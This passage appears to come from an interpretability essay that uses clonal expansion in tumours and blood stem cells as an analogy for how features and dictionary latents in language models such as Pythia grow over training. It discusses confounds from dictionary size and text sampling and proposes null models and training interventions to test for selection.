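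A single sample can also be informative. Suppose a tumour grows from one cell, all its cells are equally fit, and each division adds μ new mutations on average. A mutation that arises when there are N cells ends up in about 1/N of the final tumour. Reaching N cells takes about N divisions, so about μN mutations end up in at least that share. The number of mutations with a frequency of at least f is therefore

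M(f) ≈ μ/f

This is the neutral pattern described in *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology*. Stem cells in adult tissue follow a different neutral curve, but selection distorts it. A clone with an advantage carries along every harmless mutation its founding cell already had, which produces a bulge in the distribution at the clone's frequency. *Detecting and quantifying clonal selection in somatic stem cells* uses this bulge to estimate when the clone arose and how fast it grew.

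These methods do not always find selection. *Clonal dynamics and somatic evolution of haematopoiesis in mouse* reports no large expansions in mouse blood, and simulations without advantageous mutations reproduced the observed family trees.

For features, repeated training runs could serve the same purpose as different people in blood studies. If the same early features persist in most continuations, something about them favours survival, whereas if different ones persist each time, their survival is due to chance. Stecher and colleagues suggest that training selects broad features because they receive a learning signal from more tokens. Such a claim can be tested as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, by changing the property thought to give an advantage and checking whether survival changes. Selection in the sense of non-random survival therefore applies to features, but clonal expansion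 does not, because a circle that survives doesn't produce more circles.

### More latents for one concept

The most literal analogue of a growing clone is a concept, such as legal citation, that is represented by one latent at an early checkpoint and by four at a later checkpoint. But the number of latents depends on the dictionary's size, as it did for the repeated-text concept in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders.

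Keeping the dictionary's size constant makes checkpoints easier to compare, but concepts must then share a fixed number of latents. One concept can gain latents because another has become easier to represent. This looks like one clone displacing another in the bone marrow, except that the researcher chose the total number of latents.

The count could reflect a real change if the network has begun to distinguish more kinds of legal citation. The activations on legal citations should then vary along more dimensions, which researchers can measure without a dictionary. If the number of latents rose at several dictionary sizes and predicted the increase in dimensions, it would be a useful measure of how finely the network represents a concept, but it would not show that one latent had produced the others.

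### More tokens for one feature

A feature can also expand by firing on more tokens. The dictionary matters less here, but the result depends on the text sampled. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of the tokens in computer code and never in legal documents. Later in training, it fires on 1% of the tokens in each. In a sample that is 80% legal text and 20% code, its share of tokens grows from 0.4% to 1%. In a sample with the proportions reversed, the same change in the network shrinks its share from 1.6% to 1%.

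Stecher and colleagues use the same 20,000 tokens at every checkpoint, so a change in breadth can't come from a change of sample. But a feature that broadens on those tokens could narrow on another fixed sample. A blood sample can also misjudge the size of a clone, but the number of cells in the person's clone doesn't depend on the sample, whereas a feature's breadth is defined only for a chosen body of text. The training data would be the natural choice, since it determines how often the feature receives a learning signal.

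This kind of growth could be self-reinforcing, as it is in a clone. A feature that fires on more tokens affects the loss more often, which might strengthen it and lead it to fire on still more. Features don't copy themselves as cells do, but the same growth equation might apply. Researchers could fit the equation to each feature's breadth between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and use it to predict breadth at step 40,000. The comparison with clones would be worth keeping if these predictions were more accurate than assuming that breadth stays the same.

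### More features inside one firing set

Stecher and colleagues come closest to describing a clonal expansion when they count the latents beneath the carriers. In Pythia-160M, the number grew from 987 at step 1,000 to 1,535 (64% of active latents) at the end of training.

This count depends on both the dictionary and the text. If a larger dictionary splits every narrow latent in two, the number beneath a carrier doubles. If the sample contains no legal documents, latents for legal terms disappear from the count. The groups can also overlap. Three carriers can all contain the same 100 latents, so their group sizes add up to 300 even though there are only 100 latents. In lineage tracing, a cell belongs to only one of the clones that a researcher marked at the start, so the clone sizes add up to at most the number of cells.

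Blood research suggests first estimating how much growth to expect without any advantage, so that only growth beyond that amount needs an explanation. Broad features fire on more of other features' tokens by chance. In Pythia-410M, the median latent at the top of the hierarchy fired on 4.8% of tokens, and the median latent at the bottom on 0.9%. Researchers could estimate the growth expected by chance by shifting each new latent's firing pattern to a random position in the sample, keeping its number of firings the same, and counting how many new latents still fall beneath a carrier.

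Even a large excess could arise because the carrier and the new latents respond to related text. To show that the carrier helps new features form, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken it during training and see whether the excess changes. If it did, the new features would depend on the carrier but would not be copies of it.
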